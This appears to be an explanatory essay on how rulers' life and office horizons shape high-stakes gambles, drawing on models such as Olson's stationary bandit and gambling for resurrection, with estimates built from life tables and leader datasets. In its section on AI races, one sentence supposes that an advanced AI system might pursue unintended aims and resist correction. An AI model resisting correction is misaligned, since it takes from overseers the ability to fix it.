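# How leaders' age, security in office and time horizons affect decisions about high-stakes gambles

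## What a leader's time horizon is and how it can differ from the citizens'

A leader's time horizon is how far into the future he weighs the consequences of a decision. Political scientists and economists study it because rulers decide on wars, debts and national projects whose effects can outlast them by decades. People watching a particular government want to know whether the ruler's age or hold on office will make him more willing to take a high-stakes gamble on the country's behalf. A high-stakes gamble is a choice that could bring either a very large gain or disaster, when a safer option is available. Invading a neighbour is the usual example.

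A leader's time horizon matters more when fewer people can stop him. *The Personalist Global Order* (Gunitsky and Sinanoglu, 2026) argues that great-power policy now depends on three leaders with nuclear weapons who have removed the people willing to contradict them. If that is right, the private outlook of a few men deserves more attention than it got during the Cold War.

### Three horizons

A leader's life horizon is how long he expects to live, and his office horizon is how long he expects to stay in power. A fifty-year-old president in the last year of his final term may expect to live another thirty years but hold office for only one more. For an eighty-year-old dictator whom nobody dares to remove, the two horizons are nearly the same. Because both are expectations, a ruler who wrongly believes he is safe will act as if he were.

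Many leaders also care about things that will outlast their time in office and their own lives, such as their children, their party and their place in history. How far ahead this concern extends can be called the legacy horizon. An old king with a son to succeed him may plan as far ahead as a much younger man. But wanting a place in history may make a leader either more cautious or more willing to gamble, since he can earn one through a peace treaty or a conquest.

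### The agency problem

Economists call it an agency problem when someone decides on behalf of people whose interests differ from his own. Here the leader decides, while the citizens supply the soldiers, pay the taxes and live with most of the result. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, considered the problem particularly acute in foreign intervention, because a head of state can know far more than the public about the situation abroad. Citizens who cannot tell a sensible intervention from a reckless one will find it hard to punish the right leaders.

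Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, put a number on the gap between leader and country. They divide the leader's share of the gains from a war by his share of what the country puts at risk, and call the ratio political bias, B. At B = 1 he sees the same balance of gain and loss as the country does. Let p be the chance of winning, C the fraction of its wealth that a country loses by fighting at all, and G the fraction of the loser's wealth that the winner takes. Without any side deal, the leader wants war when

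B × p × G × (rival's wealth) > [C + (1 − p) × G] × (own country's wealth).

If two equally rich countries have even odds in a war that costs each of them 10% of its wealth, and the winner takes 20% of the loser's wealth, each country can expect to gain 10% and lose 20%. The war is a bad bet for both. A leader will still want it if B, his share of the gains divided by his share of the losses, is above 2. For example, he might have 1% of the country's wealth at stake but stand to receive 3% of the spoils. Jackson and Morelli count power and personal recognition as spoils, as well as money.

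The ratio can also fall below one. An elected leader who fears losing his job after a defeat may give losses more weight than the country does, and turn down risks that the citizens would accept. A belligerent leader can sometimes benefit his own people. When countries can buy peace with money or territory, a leader who is known to like fighting can get more from the other side. In Jackson and Morelli's model, at least one of two countries does best to choose such a leader, as long as his bias is not strong enough to cause a war the country does not want.

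That inequality leaves out when gains and losses arrive, which matters to a leader with a short time horizon. Losses that come after he has died or left office count for less with him, which raises his ratio of gain to loss. Gains that arrive too late for him lower it. A war expected to bring victory this year and decades of debt looks better to him than to a citizen of thirty, who may live with the debt for fifty years. An expensive project whose benefits arrive in twenty years looks worse to him. So a short horizon is not the same as a taste for risk, because it can make a gamble look better or worse depending on when the gains and losses arrive.

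### Olson's stationary bandit

The best-known argument that a ruler's time horizon changes how he treats his country comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson had been reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Warlords taxed their subjects heavily and kept much of the proceeds, yet most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed. Olson wanted to know why people would prefer a warlord who stayed and kept taking their money.

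His answer was that a thief who stays gains from his victims' prosperity. Roving bandits take what they find and move on, so people have little reason to produce much. A stationary bandit taxes his subjects' income every year, and he collects more in total if he leaves them enough to make work and saving worthwhile. He also gains by keeping other thieves out and by providing order and other public goods. If he receives a third of any rise in national income in tax, he will spend on these goods until the last dollar spent raises national income by only three dollars, which returns one dollar to him.

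All this assumes that the ruler expects to stay in power long enough to collect the tax. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, he gains more by taxing the mill than by seizing it only if he expects to tax it for more than twelve and a half years. If he has one year left, he gains more by seizing it. A ruler with so little time left also gains from repudiating his debts and printing money, since the inflation and ruined credit come later. In Olson's account, an autocrat with no reason to care about future output becomes a roving bandit again.

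Olson also concluded that subjects who cry "long live the king" have good reason to mean it, and good reason to want a dynasty. The eldest prince is almost never the ablest person for the job, but a king who values his son's reign will look past his own death, and his subjects benefit from this legacy horizon. Olson granted that elected leaders may have even shorter horizons than the typical autocrat, and that democracies lose a good deal of efficiency because of it. He argued that secure democracies prosper all the same because their courts and laws outlast any government, and people there sign very long contracts and set up trusts for their great-grandchildren. An autocrat cannot offer that assurance because, by definition, nobody can hold him to his promises, so even the possibility that he will become short-sighted discourages investment.

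Olson supported the argument with historical examples, such as debased coinages and confiscations, but did not test it statistically. A long horizon may also work against the country, because a ruler who means to stay for decades has a motive to hold back a middle class that could one day remove him. Plunder is also simpler than a gamble, because seizing the mill brings a certain gain now and a loss later, whereas a war may bring the ruler nothing or ruin him within the year. Only Olson's reasoning about timing carries over to gambles.

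### Regimes and their leaders

The type of regime affects how long a leader's office horizon is and how freely he can act on it. In a parliamentary democracy, the prime minister governs only while parliament supports him and can lose office at short notice. In a presidential democracy, the president serves a fixed term, often with a term limit. A mixed regime combines some democratic institutions, such as contested elections, with autocratic ones. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza remark in *Introducing Archigos* that autocracies as different as the Saudi monarchy, the Soviet Union and Mobutu's Zaire have little in common apart from not being democratic. A personalist regime is an autocracy in which one ruler has removed the rivals and institutions that could restrain him. In other autocracies, a party committee, a group of officers or a royal family may still be able to refuse the ruler.

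An autocrat can lose power without his regime ending. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014) distinguishes three outcomes: elected leaders take over, someone from the ruling group succeeds him and the regime persists, or a different group sets up a new autocracy. About half of all regime changes are from one autocracy to another. A party boss who expects a colleague to succeed him probably has less to fear from leaving office than a ruler who expects an enemy to replace him.

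Much of the statistical work on leaders draws on Archigos, a list by Goemans and colleagues of the people who actually held power in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. They generally count the prime minister in parliamentary systems, the president in presidential ones and the party chairman in communist states. For France, Finland and Portugal, which have both a president and a prime minister, they count the president because he typically controls foreign policy. They also count leaders who held power without the formal title, such as Rafael Trujillo, who kept running the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942 while he was not president.

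Half of the leaders in Archigos held office for 729 days or less, about two years. The mean is about 1,523 days, just over four years, because a small group stayed much longer, with the top 5% lasting over 16 years. Goemans and colleagues also recorded how each leader left and what happened to him within a year. Regular removal means losing office by election, term limit or retirement, and 93% of the leaders who left this way suffered no punishment. Forcible removal means losing office by coup, revolt or foreign force. Among leaders forced out by domestic opponents, a group in which Archigos includes those assassinated, only 19% escaped punishment, while 43% went into exile, 18% went to prison and 20% were killed.

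Two leaders may both expect to lose office within the year, but one expects to retire on a pension and the other expects to go to prison. The leader who expects prison may take a risky action because success might keep him in power. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection.

### Disputes and crises

Nobody has a list of high-stakes gambles, so researchers count conflicts between states instead. The broader measure is the militarized dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. A dispute can range from a single threat to a series of clashes that amounts to a war. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers 1816 to 2014.

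An international crisis is more serious. In *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007) count a clash between states as an international crisis only if their hostile dealings intensify, fighting becomes likely (or, during a war, the military balance shifts for the worse), and the clash challenges the existing order among states. They consider a particular state to be in crisis when its top decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* (2025) contains 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021.

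Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity*, estimate that an average leader has about a 1% chance of initiating an international crisis in a given year. Even if a trait doubled that chance, most leaders with the trait would start no crisis in most years. Both measures are also only rough measures of gambling. Many disputes put little at risk, and a ruler who stakes the country on a rushed technology may never appear in either dataset.

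### Correlation and causation

Evidence that leaders of a certain kind start more conflicts does not show that putting such a person in office causes conflict. For example, the online course text *Leaders and War* compares conflicts from 1875 to 2004 with a score for leaders' willingness to use force, which the political scientists Carter and Smith built from leaders' psychology, politics and background. After adjusting for borders, major-power status and years since the last conflict, it estimates that a strong dove has about a 3% chance of starting at least one conflict in a year, and a strong hawk about 6%.

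According to the text, this does not prove that leaders matter. Countries may turn to hawks because they are already at war, or the same circumstances may produce both the leader and the war. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whom the text cites, argued that reparations and the Depression had opened the way for a militarist government in Germany, and that others were ready to lead it if Hitler did not.

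It is similarly hard to tell whether a leader's age affects decisions about war. *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), by Horowitz, Stam and Ellis, uses data on more than 2,400 leaders. It found that older leaders were readier to take risks, according to Daniel Serwer's review in War on the Rocks, *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*. Studies of age conflict, and even if they all agreed, age might not be the cause. A country that senses danger might prefer an experienced leader, and experienced leaders tend to be old, so the danger would explain both the leader's age and the war.

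A leader's chance of losing office may affect whether he starts a crisis, and the crisis may in turn affect that chance. To separate the two effects, Chiozza and Goemans needed facts about a leader that directly affect either his hold on office or his decision to start a crisis, but not both. They assumed, among other things, that a leader's age affects his chance of losing office but has no effect of its own on whether he starts a crisis. That assumption is doubtful if age changes a leader's appetite for risk.

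The close-election design avoids much of this problem by comparing countries where one type of candidate barely won with countries where that type barely lost. Luck decides many of these elections, so the two groups of countries should be alike in most other ways. The method cannot be used to study dictators, the leaders with the fewest restraints.

### What an AI race is

In an AI race, governments or companies compete to be the first to build advanced AI, meaning systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work, and they do less safety work to move faster. A competitor that skips months of testing pulls ahead, and its rivals then feel pressure to skip theirs. The prize could include great wealth, military superiority and faster progress in medicine. The race could also end in catastrophe, because a system that capable might pursue aims its makers never intended and resist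 correction, or someone might use it to build weapons of mass killing. Researchers disagree widely about how likely any of this is, and some consider human extinction possible. Such a disaster might be permanent, whereas a country can rebuild after most lost wars. It would harm both the winner and countries that never entered the race, and young people would lose the most years of life.

### The questions to ask

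To judge whether a particular leader's time horizon will push him toward a gamble, an analyst first needs to know what he could win or lose, when, and what the safer course is. The next questions are how long he expects to live and to hold office, and what the evidence on age, insecure tenure and elections adds to that estimate. The analyst can then ask whether the hope of a longer life through AI would change how he weighs the risk, and use these answers to assess what he is likely to do about a race for advanced AI.

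## Writing down the gamble as the leader faces it

A leader compares a gamble with what he would have if he left things alone, so an analyst should write that down first. Suppose a ruler gets one unit of benefit from each year in office, whether it comes as money, power or the pleasure of being obeyed. Next year's unit is worth less to him than this year's for two reasons. He discounts later benefits at a yearly rate r, and he may not be there to collect them, because there is a hazard h each year that death or removal ends his rule. The sum of all the future years, each worth a little less than the one before, is

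value of office = 1 / (r + h).

If r is 2% throughout, a ruler with a hazard of 20% a year values his office at 1/0.22, or about 4.5 years' worth of benefit. A ruler with a hazard of 5% values it at 1/0.07, or about 14.3 years' worth. The first ruler has much less to lose, but that alone doesn't show that he will gamble more readily.

Whether he does depends on the prize. Suppose success would multiply his yearly benefit by k for as long as he rules, and disaster would end his rule at once. If the chance of success is p, the gamble is worth p × k / (r + h) to him, and leaving things alone is worth 1 / (r + h). He gambles if p × k is greater than 1. The hazard cancels out because the ruler with the short horizon has little to lose but also little time to enjoy what he wins. If success would double the yearly benefit, both rulers need a better than even chance.

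So a short office horizon affects the choice to gamble only when success would lengthen the horizon, or when the gains and losses arrive at different times.

The formula simplifies by treating the hazard as the same every year. In Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita's model in *Political Life Cycles*, a new ruler gradually learns which supporters he trusts and replaces the others. Those who remain expect to keep their rewards, so they defend him, and his risk of removal falls the longer he stays. His risk of death, however, rises with age. For a rough calculation, h can stand for the average hazard over the next several years.

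### When success makes office safer

Suppose now that success leaves the yearly benefit as it was but lowers the hazard from h to a smaller figure, h\*. Failure still costs the ruler everything. He gambles if

p > (r + h\*) / (r + h).

A ruler whose hazard would fall from 20% to 5% accepts the gamble at any chance of success above 7/22, or 32%, while one whose hazard would fall from 5% to 3% needs a chance above 5/7, or 71%. The insecure ruler will take a bet he will probably lose because winning would make his office worth about three times as much to him.

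Insecurity alone would not make him do this. If victory would only bring his hazard down from 20% to 18%, he needs a 91% chance of success. An analyst therefore has to find out what threatens the ruler and whether a success would remove the threat. A victory abroad may impress voters or deter plotters, but it won't stop him from dying of heart disease. Suppose two rulers both have a 20% hazard. One has a 15% yearly risk of a coup and a 5% risk of death, and the other has a 5% risk of a coup and a 15% risk of death. If victory would end the danger of a coup, the first ruler's hazard falls to 5%, and he gambles if his chance of success is above 32%. The second ruler's hazard falls only to 15%, and he needs a 77% chance. The second ruler has much less reason to gamble, even though their office horizons are equally long. He would have more reason if the prize were a longer life, which some people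 hope advanced AI will bring.

### When gains and losses arrive at different times

The same two rates determine how much weight a ruler gives today to a loss that comes in T years:

weight = e^(−(r + h) × T),

where e is about 2.718. A ruler with a 20% hazard gives a disaster ten years away a weight of 0.11. A citizen with a 2.5% yearly risk of death, who discounts at the same 2%, gives it a weight of 0.64.

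A hypothetical project brings a gain of 10 now and has a 30% chance of causing a loss of 100 in ten years. The ruler discounts the expected loss to 3.3 and wants the project to go ahead, while the citizen discounts it to 19 and would rather it didn't. They agree on the odds and the size of the loss, and differ only because the ruler does not expect to be in office when it comes.

Immediate gains can also tempt a ruler with a short horizon when the disaster would be immediate. Suppose the prize is a lump sum worth five years of benefit, such as loot that he can send abroad. It is worth the same however long he rules, but the office he risks is worth less if his horizon is short. The ruler with a 20% hazard accepts the gamble if the chance of success is above 48%, while the ruler with a 5% hazard accepts only if it is above 74%.

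The weight of 0.11 is right only if the disaster would hurt the leader solely by costing him his position or making it less pleasant. A debt crisis might be like that. A nuclear war would still harm him in retirement, so the relevant hazard is his risk of death. If he faces the same 2.5% risk as the citizen, he should give the war the same weight of 0.64, however likely he is to lose office. A long legacy horizon would raise the weight further.

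When the costs come first, a short horizon has the opposite effect. Suppose a project costs 10 now and has an even chance of bringing 40 in ten years. The citizen values the expected gain at about 13 and would accept the project. The ruler with a 20% hazard values the gain at 2.2 and rejects the project. From the citizen's point of view he is too cautious, and for the same reason he would avoid a war that he expected to bring losses at first and gains only much later.

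### Gambling for resurrection

Political scientists first worked out the link between losing office and taking risks in the case of wars that are already going badly. Citizens usually cannot tell a sensible war from a reckless one, so they have to judge a leader by the result. In Downs and Rocke's model, this rule deters leaders from reckless wars because they may lose office if the war fails. But under this rule, citizens will sometimes remove a leader who made the best decision available and was unlucky.

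The rule also gives a leader a reason to continue a war that well-informed citizens would end. If he makes peace while he is losing, they will remove him. Suppose another year of fighting would kill 20,000 people and has a 10% chance of turning the war around. Fighting on may be terrible for the country, but it gives the leader a 10% chance of staying in office when he would otherwise have none.

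In Downs and Rocke's model, the leader knows things that the voters do not. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, showed that leaders may gamble even when everybody has the same information. In their model, two countries dispute a prize, and each leader cares only about staying in office. He stays if more than half of the people who can remove him support him, and each of them is more likely to support him the larger the share of the prize he gets.

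A graph of the leader's chance of survival against his share of the prize is S-shaped. It is nearly flat at the bottom, where he is doomed, steep around the share he needs to survive, and nearly flat again at the top, where he is safe. A leader just below the steep part gains more from a somewhat better result than he loses from an equally large setback, so he prefers a gamble to a certain result equal to the gamble's average. A leader already above the share he needs prefers the certain result. Neither leader likes or dislikes risk in itself, so even one who has always been careful might gamble once he is losing.

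Goemans and Fey point out that a leader's supporters would be better off if they could promise not to punish him for losing, but they have no reason to keep that promise after he loses.

The enemy could remove the reason for gambling by offering the losing leader enough to stay in office. Whether that is possible depends on how much of the prize each leader needs. Suppose the leader who is ahead needs half to stay in office and the one who is behind needs two thirds. No division saves both of them, and the leader who is ahead does better to let his opponent gamble. If the leader who is behind needed only 40%, a settlement could keep both in office. Goemans and Fey's main result amounts to this when the side that is ahead makes the offer. Their model leaves out the damage done by fighting, but a leader who clearly prefers the gamble will still choose it if the damage is small.

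Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships without warning, illustrates the argument. Germany's leaders doubted that they could win on land. They had refused political reforms that might have satisfied the working class, so they wanted conquered land and reparations to repay the population for its sacrifices. They feared a revolution if they came away with neither. The submarines might force Britain to negotiate before American help could arrive, but they would probably also bring the United States into the war. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the campaign as an all-or-nothing bet. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the Admiralty asked him where he expected to be by autumn if Germany had not used its submarines. British leaders had less need to settle, because they expected to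 win eventually and could reward workers with the vote. In April, President Wilson asked Congress to declare war on Germany.

Goemans and Fey considered two other explanations. One is that Germany wanted to show its resolve, but it had already begun such a campaign twice and backed down both times. The other is that Germany did not trust its enemies to keep to a peace treaty and wanted better terms as insurance. To this they reply that Germany's new demands served mainly to compensate its own people. Even so, a German patriot with no office to lose might also have preferred a small chance of victory to probable defeat. It is hard in this case to separate what the leaders wanted for themselves from what they wanted for Germany, and Goemans and Fey agree that one example cannot replace a statistical test.

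### What failure can still cost the leader

Germany's rulers believed that even a disappointing peace could cost them their power and perhaps their lives. If they were right, they had little more to lose from total defeat. Truncated punishment is this limit on how much more a leader can lose when he already expects to lose nearly everything.

Suppose a leader values staying in office at 100, a quiet retirement at 40 and prison at zero, and a gamble would raise his chance of staying in office from 20% to 35%. He expects to retire if he loses office without gambling, but to go to prison if he gambles and loses. Not gambling is then worth 52 to him and gambling is worth 35, so he doesn't gamble. If he instead expects prison whenever he loses office, not gambling is worth only 20, so he gambles. The odds are the same in both cases, and the only change is in what he expects if he loses office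 without gambling.

Harsher punishment for failed gambles therefore deters a leader only if he can avoid it by behaving well. Krcmaric argues in *The Price of Justice* that international prosecution has had a perverse effect for this reason. Leaders responsible for atrocities could once flee abroad, but now that exile is less safe, they have more reason to cling to power and gamble.

The type of regime may also matter. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans argues that democracies will tend to withdraw quickly from a war they are not winning, to appease the public, and that autocracies will do the same to avoid overthrow by internal enemies. He expects leaders of mixed regimes to see little risk in fighting on. This is hard to reconcile with Downs and Rocke's account, in which a leader fights on because he would lose his job if he made peace. The disagreement depends on whether an elected leader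 who withdraws early can hope to be forgiven, and on how much worse a later, larger defeat would be for him. Reasoning alone cannot settle these questions, and the evidence on insecure leaders bears on them more directly.

### Why a wider spread of outcomes helps a weak leader

Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, give a formula for a leader's chance of surviving with and without a dispute. His supporters keep him if they expect to do better under him than under a replacement, after allowing for the cost of removing him. Let m be the margin by which he clears that line on average, so that m is negative for a leader who is likely to fall short. Good and bad news about everything else he does moves his actual performance around the average, with a standard deviation of σ. A dispute changes the average by d and adds a variance of γ². Φ(z) is the chance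 that a draw from the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, falls below z. Then

chance of survival without a dispute = Φ(m / σ)

chance of survival with a dispute = Φ((m + d) / √(σ² + γ²)).

Suppose that a dispute doubles the standard deviation without changing the average. For a leader one standard deviation below the line, the dispute raises the chance of survival from 16% to 31%, because he needs an unusually good result to survive and the dispute makes unusual results more likely. For a leader one standard deviation above the line, it lowers the chance from 84% to 69%, because it also makes the unusually bad results that would remove him more likely.

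A dispute will normally make the average worse too. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that, under very broad conditions, both sides would prefer some settlements to a risky and costly fight. Valenzuela Correa and Smith likewise expect a dispute to have a negative average payoff before any military or diplomatic effort improves it. The last column of the table assumes that the dispute lowers the average by half the original standard deviation.

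| Leader's position without a dispute | Survival, no dispute | Survival, dispute with no average cost | Survival, dispute with an average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 deviations below the line | 2% | 16% | 11% |
| 1 deviation below | 16% | 31% | 23% |
| 1 deviation above | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| 4 deviations above | over 99.9% | 98% | 96% |

The weak leader still gains from a dispute that his supporters should expect to regret. If the dispute doubles the spread, a leader one deviation below the line gains as long as it lowers the average outcome by less than one deviation, and a leader two deviations below gains as long as it lowers the average by less than two. A leader in a worse position will therefore accept a worse bet. A leader very far below the line may not gain much, though, because he will probably lose office whatever he does.

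Survival is only part of the decision. In the model, a leader also places some private value on the dispute itself, positive if he wants the fight and negative if he dislikes it. He starts the dispute if that private value is at least as large as

value of office × (chance of survival without the dispute − chance of survival with it).

The expression is negative for the weak leader, so he will fight unless he strongly dislikes fighting. The strong leader will fight only if he wants to enough to outweigh the risk to his position.

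Leaders in Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model look only one period ahead, but the value-of-office formula can account for later years. If a dispute lowers a ruler's chance of surviving the coming year by 15 percentage points, he loses about two years' worth of benefit if his hazard after that is 5%, and about eight months' worth if it is 20%. An old ruler with a firm hold on power may therefore start a war that a younger one would think too dangerous to his position, but only if he wants the war for its own sake and expects to enjoy what he wants from it soon.

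A long-serving autocrat may also have little to fear from a failed dispute. In the model, he becomes safer as he removes supporters he distrusts, which moves him towards the bottom row of the table. Saddam Hussein survived his defeat in Kuwait in 1991, after more than a decade in power, because his core supporters stayed loyal and crushed the uprisings that followed. By contrast, Anthony Eden had been Britain's prime minister for about a year and a half at the time of the Suez crisis in 1956, and he resigned in its aftermath. An autocrat in Saddam's position can start disputes because he wants to, without needing a victory to stay in power.

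Elected leaders are easiest to remove at election time, so Valenzuela Correa and Smith treat an election as lowering m. A lower m may make a gamble attractive to a leader who is likely to lose the election, but a leader with better prospects still has reason to avoid it. They conclude that the average effect of an approaching election is ambiguous unless one knows what each leader expected.

Whether a short horizon makes a leader more likely to gamble depends on when the gains and losses would arrive and whether success would prolong the horizon. Overlooking this is the most common mistake in judging a particular leader. Consider an eighty-year-old autocrat with no serious rivals who is thinking about an invasion. The fighting would be expensive from the first month, the conquered land would take ten years to pay for itself, and victory would not prolong his life. His short horizon is a reason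 to expect him not to invade. If he invades anyway, he may be thinking of his place in history, or he may wrongly believe that the war will be quick. A fifty-year-old president whose generals will remove him by the spring unless he brings them a victory is much more likely to gamble, even though he may have thirty years left to live.

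## Estimating how long a leader expects to live and to hold office

The earlier examples used invented hazards, but an analyst has to estimate the hazards for a real leader. Death and removal need separate estimates because death ends both the life horizon and the office horizon, while removal may end only the office horizon.

### The life horizon

An official life table is the best place to start. The US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* lists the average number of years left to live at each age and the chance of dying within a year, based on American death rates for 2023. The last column below is calculated from the SSA table's counts of survivors.

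| Man's age | Average years left | Chance of dying within a year | Chance of living another ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29.9 | 0.51% | 93% |
| 65 | 18.1 | 1.65% | 79% |
| 75 | 11.4 | 3.38% | 57% |
| 80 | 8.5 | 5.56% | 38% |

Women live longer, and a woman of 80 can expect another 9.8 years. A man of 80 has a 5.56% risk of dying within a year, but that risk rises every year and averages nearly 10% over the next ten. The average is the better figure to use in the value-of-office formula, because a constant risk of 5.56% would imply that he can expect another 18 years.

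Most national leaders can expect to live for many more years. In June 2026 the median age of 186 leaders was 63, according to Pew Research Center's *As Trump turns 80, who are the oldest* (2026), and an average American man of 63 has nearly 20 years left. Only 16 of the leaders were older than Donald Trump, who turned 80 that month. At American mortality rates, Paul Biya of Cameroon, the oldest at 93, could expect to live about three more years, and King Salman of Saudi Arabia, at 90, about four. Seven of the ten oldest leaders govern countries classed as "not free" by Freedom House, which rates political rights. Voters therefore cannot easily remove many of the leaders who have the fewest years left to live.

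A rich country's life table usually suits even the ruler of a poor country, because he can fly abroad for treatment. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) compares leaders of all countries with Swedes, citing earlier research that political elites live about as long as the best medicine of their time allows.

Politicians also tend to outlive the people they govern. *The comparative mortality of an elite group in the long run* (Clarke, Tran-Duy and colleagues, 2022) followed 57,561 national politicians in 11 rich countries. In the most recent years, American politicians died at 56% of the rate of other Americans of the same age and sex. The figure was 45% in Italy and 84% in Switzerland. The American ratio would cut an eighty-year-old man's risk of dying within a year from 5.56% to 3.1%. The average man has that lower risk at 74, when he can expect to live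 about twelve more years, so being a politician would add three or four years to the 8.5 that the life table gives a man of eighty. It may add less, because the ratio covers politicians of all ages and their advantage could be smaller at 80.

Governing may reduce that advantage. The Inquirer's *Presidency found 'dangerous' to leaders' health* (2015) describes a study that compared heads of government in 17 countries with the candidates who lost to them and suggested that the job takes almost three years off a leader's life. But Clarke and colleagues cite a study of close American elections in which the winners outlived the losers by about a year. An analyst might therefore reasonably make no adjustment for the effect of holding office.

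A serious illness can matter more than all these adjustments. If a doctor thinks a heart condition triples the eighty-year-old politician's annual risk of death, from 3.1% to 9.3%, the politician's estimated risk is that of an average man of 85, and he can expect to live about six more years instead of twelve.

Researchers at the University of Otago reported in 2025 on the health of 51 dead leaders of the nine nuclear-armed states. Eight died of chronic disease in office, and confirmed or possible health problems probably made another 15 leave office sooner, for a combined 45% of the group. Ariel Sharon, the Israeli prime minister, fell into a coma after a stroke. Menachem Begin, an earlier prime minister, spent his last year in office isolated at home with severe depression. The study probably overstates how often leaders fall ill in office, because it leaves out leaders who governed in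 good health and are still alive.

### The office horizon

For an elected leader, term lengths and term limits give a first estimate of the time left in office. A president who has two years left and an even chance of winning another four-year term can expect four more years. If he has reached his term limit, he can expect two, unless he evades the limit. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite a finding that over a quarter of leaders with term limits extended their terms, so it helps to check whether earlier presidents of the same country obeyed the limit. A prime minister may lose office before the next election.

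The law is a poor guide to how long a ruler will stay in office if he can ignore it. A better guide is how leaders of similar regimes have left office. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith sort regimes by the size of the winning coalition, the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. In regimes with the smallest coalitions, 24% of leaders left by regular means, domestic opponents forced out 46%, foreign powers removed 8%, and 13% died in office. In regimes with the largest coalitions, 95% left by regular means, domestic opponents forced out fewer than 1%, and 3% died in office.

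A leader's expected time in office depends partly on how long they have already served. Leaders who needed the largest coalitions were the least likely to lose office in their first year, but after ten years those who needed smaller coalitions were more likely to still be in power. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) said that a personalist ruler who has lasted 20 years is most likely to leave office by dying.

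Chiozza and Goemans found a similar pattern among leaders who governed between 1919 and 1992. The risk of losing office fell the longer a leader had been in power, although it was higher for leaders who had outlasted the usual tenure in their country. Economic growth lowered the risk, and older leaders were more likely to lose office. They estimated the yearly chance of losing office in a country at peace at about 7% for autocrats, 15% for leaders of mixed regimes and 17% for democratic leaders.

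They did not count natural deaths as losing office, so an analyst has to add the risk of death. For an autocrat of 80, adding the life table's 5.6% risk of death brings the hazard of leaving office in the coming year to about 12%.

### Separating regular from forcible removal

A single estimate of the risk of losing office can obscure how much a leader has to fear, because most leaders who are forced out suffer for it afterwards, while few who leave by regular means do. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, estimated the risks of regular and forcible removal separately, using 2,130 leaders who held power between 1919 and 2003. When he estimated the risk of forcible removal, he treated leaders who retired as people who might have faced a coup later if they had stayed.

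Separate estimates for each type of removal show that older leaders ran a higher risk of regular removal, but age had no statistically significant effect on forcible removal. An analyst who used only the combined risk might conclude that an old dictator was in danger of a coup, when much of the added risk came from retirements and lost elections.

A leader who had himself seized power by force was more likely to lose it by force. For leaders who stayed out of international conflict, Goemans's estimates imply these chances of forcible removal within five years of taking office:

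| Regime | Leader took office by regular means | Leader took office by force |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary democracy | 5% | 8% |
| Presidential democracy | 9% | 14% |
| Autocracy | 14% | 21% |
| Mixed regime | 23% | 33% |
| Regime in transition | 25% | 36% |

His estimates of regular removal are too imprecise to use in the same way, and for elected leaders the electoral calendar is a better guide. But he found that autocrats who took office by regular means and stayed at peace had almost no risk of regular removal in their first five years. Such an autocrat who takes office at 75 has an 86% chance of avoiding forcible removal for five years and, by the life table, an 81% chance of living that long. If the two risks are independent, he has about a 70% chance of still being in power at 80.

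The risks stop being independent if his supporters learn that he is seriously ill. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's account, supporters stay loyal because they expect the ruler to go on rewarding them, and a dead ruler cannot. Let s be the chance that an established ruler lives to the next period, and c the chance that a new ruler would keep a particular supporter. If the supporter stays loyal, his chance of keeping his place is s + (1 − s) × c. If he helps a rival take power, it is only c. The difference is

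advantage of loyalty = s × (1 − c).

If c is 10%, a ruler who is certain to live offers an advantage of 0.9. If he has an even chance of living, the advantage falls to 0.45, and a rival can win the supporter over with a much smaller bribe. Illness weakens loyalty less in a democracy because supporters lose less when the leader changes.

To test this, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared leaders who would soon die of a chronic illness, which insiders had probably noticed, with leaders who would soon die of causes nobody could have foreseen. They found that the expectation of an early death greatly increased the risk of overthrow, especially in autocracies. The evidence is indirect, because they had to infer what supporters knew from how leaders later died. But it fits the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 and of Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986. Both were chronically ill, and the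 people who might have suppressed the protests against them did not. Learning that an autocrat has cancer is therefore a reason to raise the estimated risk of forcible removal as well as of death.

### What happens to the regime when a ruler dies

A ruler with little time left may still care whether his regime survives him. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. Their Good Authority article, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, reports that the regime was intact a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. Coups took place in the year of the death in only 6% of cases. The people around the dead ruler had chosen to support him and usually preferred agreeing on a successor to risking their privileges in a fight. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016,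 power passed to his prime minister, although the constitution assigned it to the chairman of the Senate.

When autocratic leaders left office in other ways, only 43% of their regimes were intact a year later. Comparing these regimes with those whose leaders died in office exaggerates how much the manner of leaving matters, because many of the other leaders fell to coups and revolts, which are often attempts to end the regime. The rulers who died in office had also governed for 16 years on average, which suggests that their regimes were already hard to overthrow.

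For a ruler who wants his regime to last, these figures are a reason for caution. He can expect it to outlive him even if he doesn't gamble, and a lost war might destroy it. Most of the danger comes soon after his death. Of the regimes that survived the first year, about one in eight fell in the next four, or roughly 3% a year. An eighty-year-old ruler who cares about the regime as much as about his own position should give a disaster ten years away nearly as much weight as a much younger citizen would.

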